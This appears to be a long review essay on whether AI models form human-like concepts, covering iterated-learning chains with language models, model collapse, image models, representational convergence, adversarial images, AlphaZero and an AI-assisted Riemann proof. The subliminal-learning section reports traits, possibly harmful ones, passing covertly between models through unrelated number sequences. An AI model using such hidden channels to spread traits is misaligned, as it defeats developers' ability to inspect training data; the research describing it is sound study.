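Imel and Zaslavsky then repeated the human colour chains with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3. In each generation, a model received a prompt containing some colours with invented names, such as *tovo* and *feglu*, and then named all 330 colours. A random sample of its answers became the examples in the next prompt. Each prompt had six times as many examples as words, as in the human experiment. The researchers gave the colours as numbers, without telling the models that the numbers stood for colours. They also added chains with 14 words.

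The chains began with random names. The vocabularies of all four models then became more efficient and more like human languages, and came close to the theoretical limit after about four generations. But only Gemini's vocabularies covered the whole range of complexity found in human languages. The other three models ended up with simpler systems.

Many chains became more complex at first and then slowly simpler. A listener learns almost nothing about a colour from a random name, so a vocabulary has to gain some order before it carries many bits. Carr and colleagues would expect the slow decline from learners who favour simplicity. Thirteen generations may not have been enough to show where it ends.

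Four smaller models, with about three to seven billion weights, did much worse. Imel and Zaslavsky ran 20 chains with them, and 19 ended with a single word for all colours. The other ended with two. The researchers attribute such failures to limited in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Each prompt also included the model's last ten answers, to imitate short-term memory. Without them, even the large models ended up with a single word more often.

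The researchers ran the 14-word chains with a simple program that gave each colour the name of the most similar example, to check whether the task was too easy. Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, but the other large models' vocabularies were less human-like. Shifting the final colour categories along the range of hues made Gemini's vocabularies clearly worse, while the results for the other models were less conclusive.

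Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficient categories and are not merely imitating their training text. I would put it more weakly, because only the prompt changed from one generation to the next. Every generation used the same weights, already trained on a huge amount of human writing about colour.

The theorem about chains predicts that this kind of process will reveal a learner's prior, and here the prior reflects everything the model was trained on. A model could recognise three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour and use the invented words for familiar categories. Gemini's vocabularies became more like those of real languages than the human chains' vocabularies did, which is easier to explain if the model drew on what it had learned about colour words. The researchers say that the origin of the bias is unclear.

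The researchers also tried Gemini on pictures of the 64 circles from the simplicity experiment, with four words. In the four chains they show, the categories became compact and depended on both the size of the circle and the angle of the line, whereas people had almost always ended up using only one. This may be a real difference between Gemini and people, but the researchers call the test preliminary and didn't measure how efficient these categories were.

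Most of these models failed to keep complex vocabularies, but that may be weak evidence about current systems, because all of the models are now old and the larger ones usually did better.

### Models trained on their own text

In those chains, only the prompt changed from one generation to the next. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) changed the weights. Models that learn from text written by earlier models can undergo model collapse, in which rare expressions disappear and the text becomes less varied. The researchers wanted to know whether model collapse follows the same course as the changes in a language passed along a chain of human learners.

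The researchers used two models from 2023 with seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy wrote the passages for the next generation. Because every generation started from the same original model, only the text passed from one to the next. Each chain lasted ten generations, and they ran every condition five times.

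They scored structure by checking whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammar. For example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book is similar in meaning to one about a teacher giving a student a prize. If both also follow the same grammatical pattern, the pair raises the score. Ordinary human text scored 0.43.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the training text. They kept all of it, a random 70%, or the best 70% according to a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. That model judged whether a passage could be used to answer questions, whether it was consistent, and whether its meaning survived in a summary. These are the scores for Llama 2:

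| Generation | All text kept | Best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

With a random 70%, the score ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. Mistral's results were similar. Scores on a separate test of whether the models could understand new combinations of familiar words followed the same pattern. Without a filter, they rose from 0.34 to 0.39 and then fell to 0.21, but with the quality filter they ended at 0.41.

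Guo and colleagues explain this using Kirby and colleagues' earlier finding that learning favours simple languages, while communication preserves distinctions. At first, simplifying the text removes irregularities and makes its structure clearer. If nothing rewards useful distinctions, further simplification removes some of that structure too. The quality filter acts like a listener by rejecting passages that don't convey their content.

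The losses resembled those in human languages. Without a filter, the share of regular forms among the tested English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived all ten. The rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared sooner than basic ones, such as subject-verb-object.

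Part of the cause is how models write. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words, and the researchers set it to 0.8, which makes likely words even likelier. If people used one of two wordings 70% of the time, a model that had learned this exactly would use it 74% of the time at that temperature. If each new model also learned exactly from the previous one's text, the rarer wording would fall from 30% to 4% by the sixth generation. The researchers also excluded the least likely words once the others' probabilities added up to 95%, so at 4% the rarer wording would disappear. Like learners who pick the likeliest language, models that write this way exaggerate their biases. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the peak in the structure score from the fourth generation to the second.

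The evidence for the role of communication is less direct. The early rise could mean only that training removed errors from messy text, so Guo and colleagues also started with artificial text that was already completely regular. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. The quality filter also differs from a real listener because it is a model trained on human text, so it introduces human standards from outside the chain, whereas two people in a communication game learn only whether they have understood each other. The researchers got a similar result with an evaluator from a different family of models, but it had also learned from human text.

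The experiment measured the grammar of sentences, not how models group things, so it doesn't show that their concepts degrade in the same way. Guo and colleagues also cite research by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that models don't collapse if developers add new text instead of replacing the old text.

### People and models inventing words together

Giving a model a partner to talk to adds communication more directly. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models, and 15 mixed pairs. The model was Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Each pair learned random words for 15 pictures, which varied in shape, colour and number. The partners then took turns describing pictures for each other to identify. Afterwards, each partner named all 27 possible pictures.

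People and models differed most obviously in memory. Before the game, people reproduced only 10% of the words correctly. The models got 45% exactly right, but the answers were in their prompts.

Pairs of people improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the last. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving. The models' words were also longer and more repetitive. By the end, 62% of the models' words were distinct, compared with 84% of people's. So even with communication, models tended to use the same word for several pictures. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the instruction to communicate well may have been too weak. Alternatively, the models may have used the other pictures they could choose from to work out what an ambiguous word meant.

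The mixed pairs did worst, with 66% correct, but they were still improving when the game ended. Their languages were closer to people's than to models', with shorter and more varied words. The researchers conclude that the models were more flexible partners than the people. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to keep human categories, but the experiment supplied the shapes, colours and numbers, so it tested how the partners named categories more than which ones they formed.

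Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that developers should include people in training and should reward models for being understood. They also describe a 2024 reply to research on model collapse. In that reply, Smith and colleagues suggested that a need to be expressive could stop models from drifting towards a few empty sentences or unreadable text.

### Transfer without shared words

Models can also pass on traits in ways that people can't follow. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that broke the required format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. Harmful tendencies could spread the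 same way.

The trait usually did not transfer when the two models had different origins. It also did not transfer when the researchers put the numbers in a prompt instead of training a model on them. The numbers therefore did not encode the trait in a way that any reader could decode.

We can see why a shared origin matters in a very simple network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by Δ, and a student with the teacher's original weights takes a small step toward matching the teacher's output for some input x. The step is proportional to (Δ·x)x, so its overlap with the teacher's own change is proportional to (Δ·x)², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in general, if the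 student starts with the teacher's original weights and takes a small enough step.

Human teaching is different because a word for "owl" has to be learnable by people with different brains and experiences, who hear only a few examples of it. The number sequences only have to affect a near-copy of the model that generated them, so there is no pressure for them to convey a category that anyone else could learn.

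Models can also exchange their internal states directly, without putting them into words. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li pause one model partway through its processing, combine its internal activity with another model's, and then let the first model continue.

In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested whether one network could give another a single new concept like this. Their networks represent each concept as a list of 20 numbers. Given the list for "apple" and a picture, a network judges whether the picture shows an apple. In each of 100 trials, a teacher network learned 100 categories of picture and a student network learned all but one of them. The researchers then trained a third network to translate the teacher's lists into the student's, and used it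 to send the student the missing concept.

The students recognised the new category 73% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, without any change to their weights. This worked partly because the two networks had arranged their concepts somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.35), although they had trained separately. But people had chosen and labelled all the categories, and the networks shared 99 of them before the transfer, so this is not evidence that the networks would have formed the same concepts independently.

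Unlike a word, a list of 20 numbers can vary continuously, and in the colour game continuous messages removed the pressure to form efficient categories. But the lists are short, so a network still has to compress what it has learned. Whether models that exchange internal states keep compact concepts may therefore depend on how much they can send at once.

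## What concepts do AI systems form without human words?

Some AI systems learn without human text. An image model can learn from photographs alone, and a chess program can learn by playing against itself. If such systems form the same categories as people, generations of human teaching can't be the only source of those categories. But people took the photographs and invented the game, so human concepts may still influence what these systems learn.

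### Image models that learn without labels

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Mathilde Caron and colleagues trained an image model called DINO on unlabelled photographs. They took several crops of each photograph, altered the colours of some, and trained the network to give the same output for all of them. The output therefore had to depend on what the crops had in common, which was often the main object, rather than on what differed between them.

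The researchers then checked whether pictures of the same kind of thing had ended up close together. They gave each new picture the label of the most similar training pictures, using labels the network had never seen. There were 1,000 possible labels, including more than 100 breeds of dog, and this method chose the right one 78.3% of the time. A network can therefore form many human categories, even narrow ones, without being taught their names. Xie and Alanwar report that image models trained without language now match models trained with it.

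But people had chosen the photographs. DINO's photographs came from ImageNet, which researchers built by searching the web for the names of things and keeping the pictures that clearly showed them. Removing the labels doesn't undo that selection. ImageNet has many clear pictures of cups and bowls, but probably few of things that could be either. The squares in Perfors and Navarro's experiment had similar gaps, and the words people used came to divide the squares at those gaps. Photographers also tend to put the thing they would name in the middle of the picture.

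The training method also affects which concepts a network forms. A network trained to treat a red cup and a bluer copy of it as the same picture will learn to give colour less weight. The students who learned the alien language also ignored colour, but the researchers built that preference into DINO's training.

Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake avoided some of these problems in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020). They trained networks without labels on video from cameras worn by three young children, and the networks still learned to represent everyday categories of objects. Nobody had framed the video to show a particular kind of thing, though the children chose where to look and people had made most of the objects in their homes.

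The choice of pictures also affects how closely a model resembles the human brain. Raugel and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained versions of a later model, DINOv3, on different kinds of images and compared them with recordings of human brain activity. The models that most resembled the brain were the largest ones trained on the most pictures of ordinary human surroundings, rather than on satellite images or pictures of cells. Satellite images also show the world people live in, so the resemblance seems to depend on training with pictures taken from a human point of view.

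### Where image models and people disagree

Researchers often compare models with people by asking which of three pictures is the odd one out. A model can answer without words, because the researchers can find the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and count the third as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives a lizard and a leaf a similarity of 0.7, a lizard and a trout 0.5, and a leaf and a trout 0.2. Its odd one out is the trout, whereas most people would probably choose the leaf.

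In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected judgments like these from 473 people. Some sets had three pictures from very different categories, some had three from a single category, and some had two from one category and one from another. The researchers scored each model by how often it agreed with the majority of people, and each person the same way against the others, where guessing would score 33%.

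| Comparison | Original models | People | Models after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 89% | Up to 93% |

Models that learned without labels matched people most closely in the first two rows. DINOv2 did best on very different categories, and the original DINO did best within a category. On the last comparison, the best models were those that had learned from category labels or by matching pictures with captions. Labels may teach a model where one category ends and another begins without teaching it how the categories relate. This conclusion is tentative because the models also differed in size and training data.

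One of the label-trained models placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People know that a lizard has more in common with a fish than with a leaf, even if it looks more like the leaf.

To close the gap, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large model to match people's odd-one-out choices for pictures of 1,854 objects. They used a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and mix the features a model already has but can't add new ones. The adjusted model then judged many other pictures, and the researchers trained several models to match its judgments. On very different categories, these models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because people often disagree, and a majority vote removes many individual quirks.

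Human teaching therefore closed the gap, although without words. But a linear transformation was enough for the first model, so it must already have had much of the necessary information and weighted it differently.

The further training also helped the models learn new categories from a single labelled picture. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet pictures rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. Human concepts have to be learnable from few examples, so it makes sense that a model whose concepts are arranged more like human ones would learn better from one example. An image model trained on millions of pictures has much less need for such an arrangement, and these models hadn't fully developed it without the further training.

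### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models could also agree with one another without agreeing fully with people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, and as models improve, they recover more of what cast the shadows. The idea is similar to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but is specifically about the embeddings inside neural networks.

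Two models' embeddings are hard to compare directly, because a given number in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which things each model places close together. Suppose an image model sees four photographs, a language model reads their captions, and we find the nearest neighbour of each item:

| Item | Nearest by photograph | Nearest by caption | Same neighbour? |
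|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | Sheep | Wolf | No |
| Wolf | Poodle | Poodle | Yes |
| Sheep | Poodle | Wolf | No |
| Cloud | Sheep | Sheep | Yes |

The models agree on two of the four items, so their score is 0.5. Guessing would give 0.33, because each item has three possible neighbours. With more items, researchers usually list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and average the share that appears on both lists.

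Comparing photographs with captions is useful because the language model has learned human categories from text. If an image model trained without labels has the same neighbours, some of the groupings in people's words must also be visible in photographs.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also agreed more with image models. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. But the highest agreement scores between image and language models were only about 0.16 on 1,024 captioned pictures. At that score, the models shared an average of fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. The researchers left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement or major differences.

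"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, larger models are better at finding the best one, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions. This tendency is a bias the networks share, so even complete convergence wouldn't show that the world alone was responsible.

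### Why pictures and text could lead to the same place

Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically how models could converge in an idealised world. They considered models that learn which things tend to occur together. If f(a) is the list of numbers that represents a thing a, such a model ends up with

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant

The left side measures how similar the model makes a and b. On the right, P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and P(a,b) is how often they occur together. Suppose cups appear in 10% of scenes and saucers in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes. If they appear together in 4%, which is eight times as often, the logarithm is 3 bits. A model that learns this places cups and saucers close together.

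Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events produce the same photograph or the same caption. The photographs and captions then have the same probabilities as the events, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities between events. This is one of the clearest arguments that the world can determine concepts, because the result doesn't depend on the learner's own preferences.

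However, real captions don't meet this condition. In a language with a "grue" word, a green cup and a blue cup could have the same caption, which wouldn't record the difference in color. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which is hard to put into words, and a belief in free speech, which is hard to show in an image. They suggest that when two sources contain different information, models can agree only about what the sources share.

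The probabilities also depend on what people chose to record. If people often photograph cups with saucers but rarely photograph cups in a sink, a model will overestimate how often cups and saucers appear together. Two models could then converge on representations that reflect what interests people, much as communicative need affects a vocabulary.

As a test, the researchers compared how colours occur together in photographs and in text. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception. But cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes, so even this agreement isn't independent of human biology.

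Huh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that models could become more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible, because researchers often want AI to think like people and most models run on similar hardware.

### How much do the models really agree?

Some similarity between models can be an artefact of their size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, larger models usually have longer embeddings, and when examples are limited, some common measures give long embeddings a positive score even if they are unrelated. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives more chances for a high score by luck. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a high score by luck, 100 independent comparisons would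 have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each picture had the wrong caption. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance, and they counted only similarity above that level. After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence disappeared from measures of the embeddings' overall arrangement. The same things were still neighbours in different models, but the distances between them did not match. The researchers called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

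*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each model into a network with the shortest possible total length and no loops, then checked which links two models shared. This agreement also tended to grow as models became more capable, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

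Distances matter for concepts because they determine where the gaps between categories are. Suppose one model places a cup, a mug and a bowl at 0, 1 and 5 along a line, and another places them at 0, 4 and 5. Both link the cup to the mug and the mug to the bowl. But if we split the objects into two groups by distance, the mug goes with the cup in the first model and with the bowl in the second. Two models can therefore have the same links between objects but different categories.

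Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In the example with four items, both models matched the cloud with the sheep because no other item was closer. If we added a snowdrift and an umbrella, the image model might match the cloud with the snowdrift and the language model with the umbrella. In Koepke and colleagues' own example, an image model searching a large collection for the nearest match to a car may find another car at the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

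Researchers tested how well image models and language models agree by giving them more pictures and captions to search. The agreement score for an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept much higher scores, between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection can't fully explain the drop. But when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between image and language models stayed about the same. In a collection of 15 million, that 1% is 150,000 items, which is more like a broad category than a set of close matches.

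Newer models didn't clearly continue the trend towards convergence either. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. Models that scored better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more closely with image models, although the trend partly continued for tests of everyday language. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only some of the disagreement.

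Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. The drop in larger collections supports this, but another of their measures shows a weaker contrast. It compares how models rank the similarity of pictures within a category and the similarity of whole categories. Within a category, agreement between image and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between image models. For whole categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the lowest score between two image models.

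Their conclusion is compatible with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that image models often differed from people on comparisons between very different categories, because the two studies measured different things. A test of nearest neighbours can show that a model keeps dogs together and fish together, but not whether it places dogs closer to fish than to ferns. Image models can therefore find many of the same groups as people and still relate those groups to one another differently.

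Whether models appear to form the same concepts depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. The evidence supports some shared structure, especially in which things models group together, but not convergence on a single set of concepts.

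A philosophical objection would apply even if the measures agreed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't show what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to every dog in a collection of photographs and to nothing else there. It might represent dogs, or anything that is either a dog or a certain kind of furry rug. If the collection has no such rugs, researchers can't tell which from any similarity score and have to test the network on things outside the collection.

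### What adversarial images reveal

Adversarial images are pictures altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. An altered picture of an apple can still look like an apple to us while a model labels it a toaster with high confidence. Although the model labels ordinary apples as we do, its categories must have different boundaries from ours.

A simple classifier shows how tiny changes can have such a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "toaster". A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If all the weights are the same size and we change every number slightly at random, most of the effects cancel out. If each change instead raises the score, the effects add up, and the total is about 388 (the square root of 150,528) times as large as the typical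 random effect. Ordinary variation between photographs will therefore almost never produce such a large effect, but someone who looks for changes that do can find them easily.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) showed that a model that misclassifies a picture can be responding to real patterns in it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a classifier put them in the wrong category, then labelled them with that category. A picture that looked like a dog to people might now have the label "cat". A new network trained on these pictures recognised ordinary cats much more often than chance, so the faint patterns that had fooled the first classifier must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

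Photographs contain more than one set of patterns that can separate cats from dogs, and people and neural networks rely on different ones. The patterns a learner uses therefore depend partly on the learner, even when the data and labels are the same. This is a problem for the idea that the world's structure is enough to determine concepts.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to change which patterns a network uses. They gave it each picture at several resolutions and combined the evidence. A faint pattern of pixels tends to disappear when a picture is blurred, but the outline of an elephant remains. The network still learned from labelled pictures, but the researchers gave it no extra human judgments about where the boundaries should be.

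The changes needed to fool this network made much more sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which describes these examples, takes the result as evidence that human-like visual categories depend on how a network is built.

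But the network's boundaries still differed from people's. Jie Zhang and colleagues attacked the method more effectively in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). On a test with ten categories, they cut the network's accuracy on slightly altered pictures from 62% to 11%. Seeing pictures at several resolutions seems to have made the network rely more on features that people use, without ending its reliance on others. This is still evidence that a fairly general bias can make categories more human-like without anyone teaching them.

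### Chess concepts that people could learn

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games or advice, so it couldn't have picked up chess concepts from people. Even so, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its internal activity contained information about many concepts human players use, such as king safety. Playing the same game seems to have been enough to lead people and the program to some of the same ideas.

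In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that people didn't already have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity for the continuation it selected with its activity for worse ones. They looked for a direction in that activity, meaning a weighted combination of a few of its parts, that consistently separated the two. Each such direction was a candidate concept, such as a type of plan.

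Many directions could separate two sets of positions without being useful or new, so the researchers filtered the candidates for usefulness and novelty. To test for novelty, they recorded the network's activity on positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a candidate if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than the patterns from human games could. This test is indirect because human players may understand an idea that seldom appears in their games.

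The other filter tested whether a candidate concept could be taught. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the stronger version's moves in positions that were good examples of the concept, then tested it on new positions involving the same concept. If it chose the stronger version's moves more often than before, it had learned something general rather than memorising the examples.

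This filter works like a transmission bottleneck, but the student was an earlier version of the same program. The experiment with owls and number sequences showed that closely related networks can pass each other things that other learners can't pick up, so the researchers also needed to test people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, although some improved much more than others.

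The study had only four players and no comparison group, so we can't be sure that they learned the concepts. They may have become used to the kind of position the researchers had chosen, or learned to look for less obvious moves. Still, the result suggests that a system can find useful ideas without human teaching, and that experts can then learn those ideas from examples. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had filtered out those that even another version of the program failed to pick up.

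Chess also leaves less room for different concepts than ordinary life does, because its rules are exact and people and AlphaZero have the same aim. If some of AlphaZero's ideas are still new to world champions, sharing a world and a goal isn't enough to make two kinds of learner find all the same concepts.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent checks confirmed the proof.

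A proof too long to read in a lifetime doesn't necessarily show that AI reasons with concepts people can't use. On 25 November, five days after one such proof appeared, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The ideas needed to prove the theorems can't have shrunk that much in five days. Landymore (2026) also reports, in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Alpöge admitted he had made the original longer as a joke and said, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

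The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the concepts it uses. The proof has to spell out steps that mathematicians would skip, and it can repeat an argument many times instead of stating it once in general form. A shorter proof also isn't always easier to understand. Sernau's group produced a second version meant to be more readable, which has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one.

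It is too early to know how well people can learn the proof's ideas. With help from several AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide that aims to explain the proof in the style of traditional number theory. The guide works through the simplest case of the construction in full and reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements in familiar terms, but it relies on the Lean version to prove those statements. So at least the outline can be put into language that mathematicians already use. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk about the proof.

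Others think the proof doesn't give mathematicians what they want. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. That is reasonable, but a proof can be correct before anyone has explained it well. If people still don't understand the ideas in this one after two weeks, that doesn't show the ideas are beyond them.

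*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the result to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts in 2016. But the proof is a weaker example than AlphaZero of concepts formed without human words, because Claude learned from a great deal of human mathematics and the Lean proof uses many published results. To find out whether the proof contains new concepts, mathematicians could search its shorter versions for definitions that have no counterpart in earlier work. They could then test whether people who learn these definitions can use them to solve other problems, as the grandmasters had to do with new positions.

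## Does lacking the bottleneck mean that AI will diverge from human concepts?

Developers can copy everything a model has learned without turning it into examples for a new learner. If human concepts owe their shape to teaching, it may seem to follow that AI systems will form different ones. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Human concepts are the way they are mainly because people had to teach them to one another from a few examples.
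2. AI systems don't face that pressure.
3. Nothing else pushes AI systems toward the same concepts.

Teaching is unlikely to explain all human concepts. Babies who had not learned words for cats or dogs still grouped them according to the pictures they saw, and names for conspicuous animals tend to follow the gaps between local species. Teaching probably had more influence on concepts for things with less clear divisions, such as containers. Even there, if each learner in a chain picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to how probable it seems, the chain only reproduces the biases the learners started with, so teaching may reveal human biases more than it creates them.

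AI systems mostly escape the pressure of the bottleneck. A model faces a bottleneck when it learns invented words from a prompt or trains on a sample of another model's text, but developers can usually get around it by copying the weights.

The weakest premise is that nothing else pushes AI systems toward human concepts, because a single other pressure would make it false, and training on human text is one. A model that learns to predict Cantonese text has to distinguish maternal from paternal grandmothers, even though it never had to teach that distinction to a child.

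A more careful version of the argument is that other pressures exist but are too weak to make an AI's concepts match ours everywhere. This version is much harder to rule out, but it leaves open which concepts would differ. That depends on how much of the agreement comes from the world. This will matter more if future systems learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human writing.

### Summaries of what matters at a distance

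If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, AI systems should reach many human concepts even without human text. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed it, and *Natural Abstraction*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives his original statement. He claimed that for most systems, the information that matters far away takes far fewer numbers to describe than the system itself, and that these short summaries are the concepts people typically use. He also claimed that many different kinds of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

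For example, AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that describing every atom in a wheel would take more than 10²⁶ numbers. But we need only a few to predict how the wheel will affect the rest of a car, such as its shape and how fast it is turning.

Wentworth's standard example, explained in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a sealed box. Whenever two molecules collide, any error in our estimate of their speeds grows. If every collision made the error ten times larger, an error of one part in a trillion would be as large as the speed itself after 12 collisions. No observer can measure the molecules perfectly, so after a short time only a few facts still help to predict the gas: its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Wentworth argues that this holds for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on how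 gases behave rather than how the observer thinks.

The hypothesis allows for other ways of thinking about a gas, such as simulating the molecules one by one, but this would take enormous amounts of computing power and data for very little gain. Wentworth therefore expects capable minds to converge on the usual concepts. Unusual goals may not change this. Even someone who only cared where one particular molecule would be in an hour could do little better than start from the energy of the gas and the size of the box.

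### Two batches of coin tosses

Gases are unusually well understood, so Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell looked for a general test of which concepts different minds can share. *Natural Latents* (2025) describes the test in terms of latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly but that explain what people do observe. A coin's bias is a latent, because we see only the tosses.

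Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone tosses it 20 times, and we split the results into two batches of ten. The bias is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that the bias explains the whole connection between the batches. Before we know the bias, nine heads in one batch make us expect mostly heads in the other. Once we know it, the first batch tells us nothing more about the second:

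P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two batches and Λ is the bias.

The second condition is redundancy, which means that either batch alone is enough to work out the bias:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

H(Λ | X₁) is our remaining uncertainty, in bits, about the bias after seeing the first batch. We start with one bit because the two possible biases are equally likely. After ten tosses, an average of only 0.003 bits remains, so redundancy nearly holds. After a single toss, 0.47 bits remain. So the bias is a good natural latent for batches of ten tosses but a poor one for single tosses.

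Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the bias. Bob makes the same predictions about the tosses but uses a different concept, which also explains the whole connection between the batches. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's concept can then be worked out from Bob's. Each batch reveals the bias, so the batches have it in common. Bob's concept explains everything they have in common, so it must contain the bias too. The proof also covers approximate cases like this one, where anyone who knew the value of Bob's concept would have at most about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

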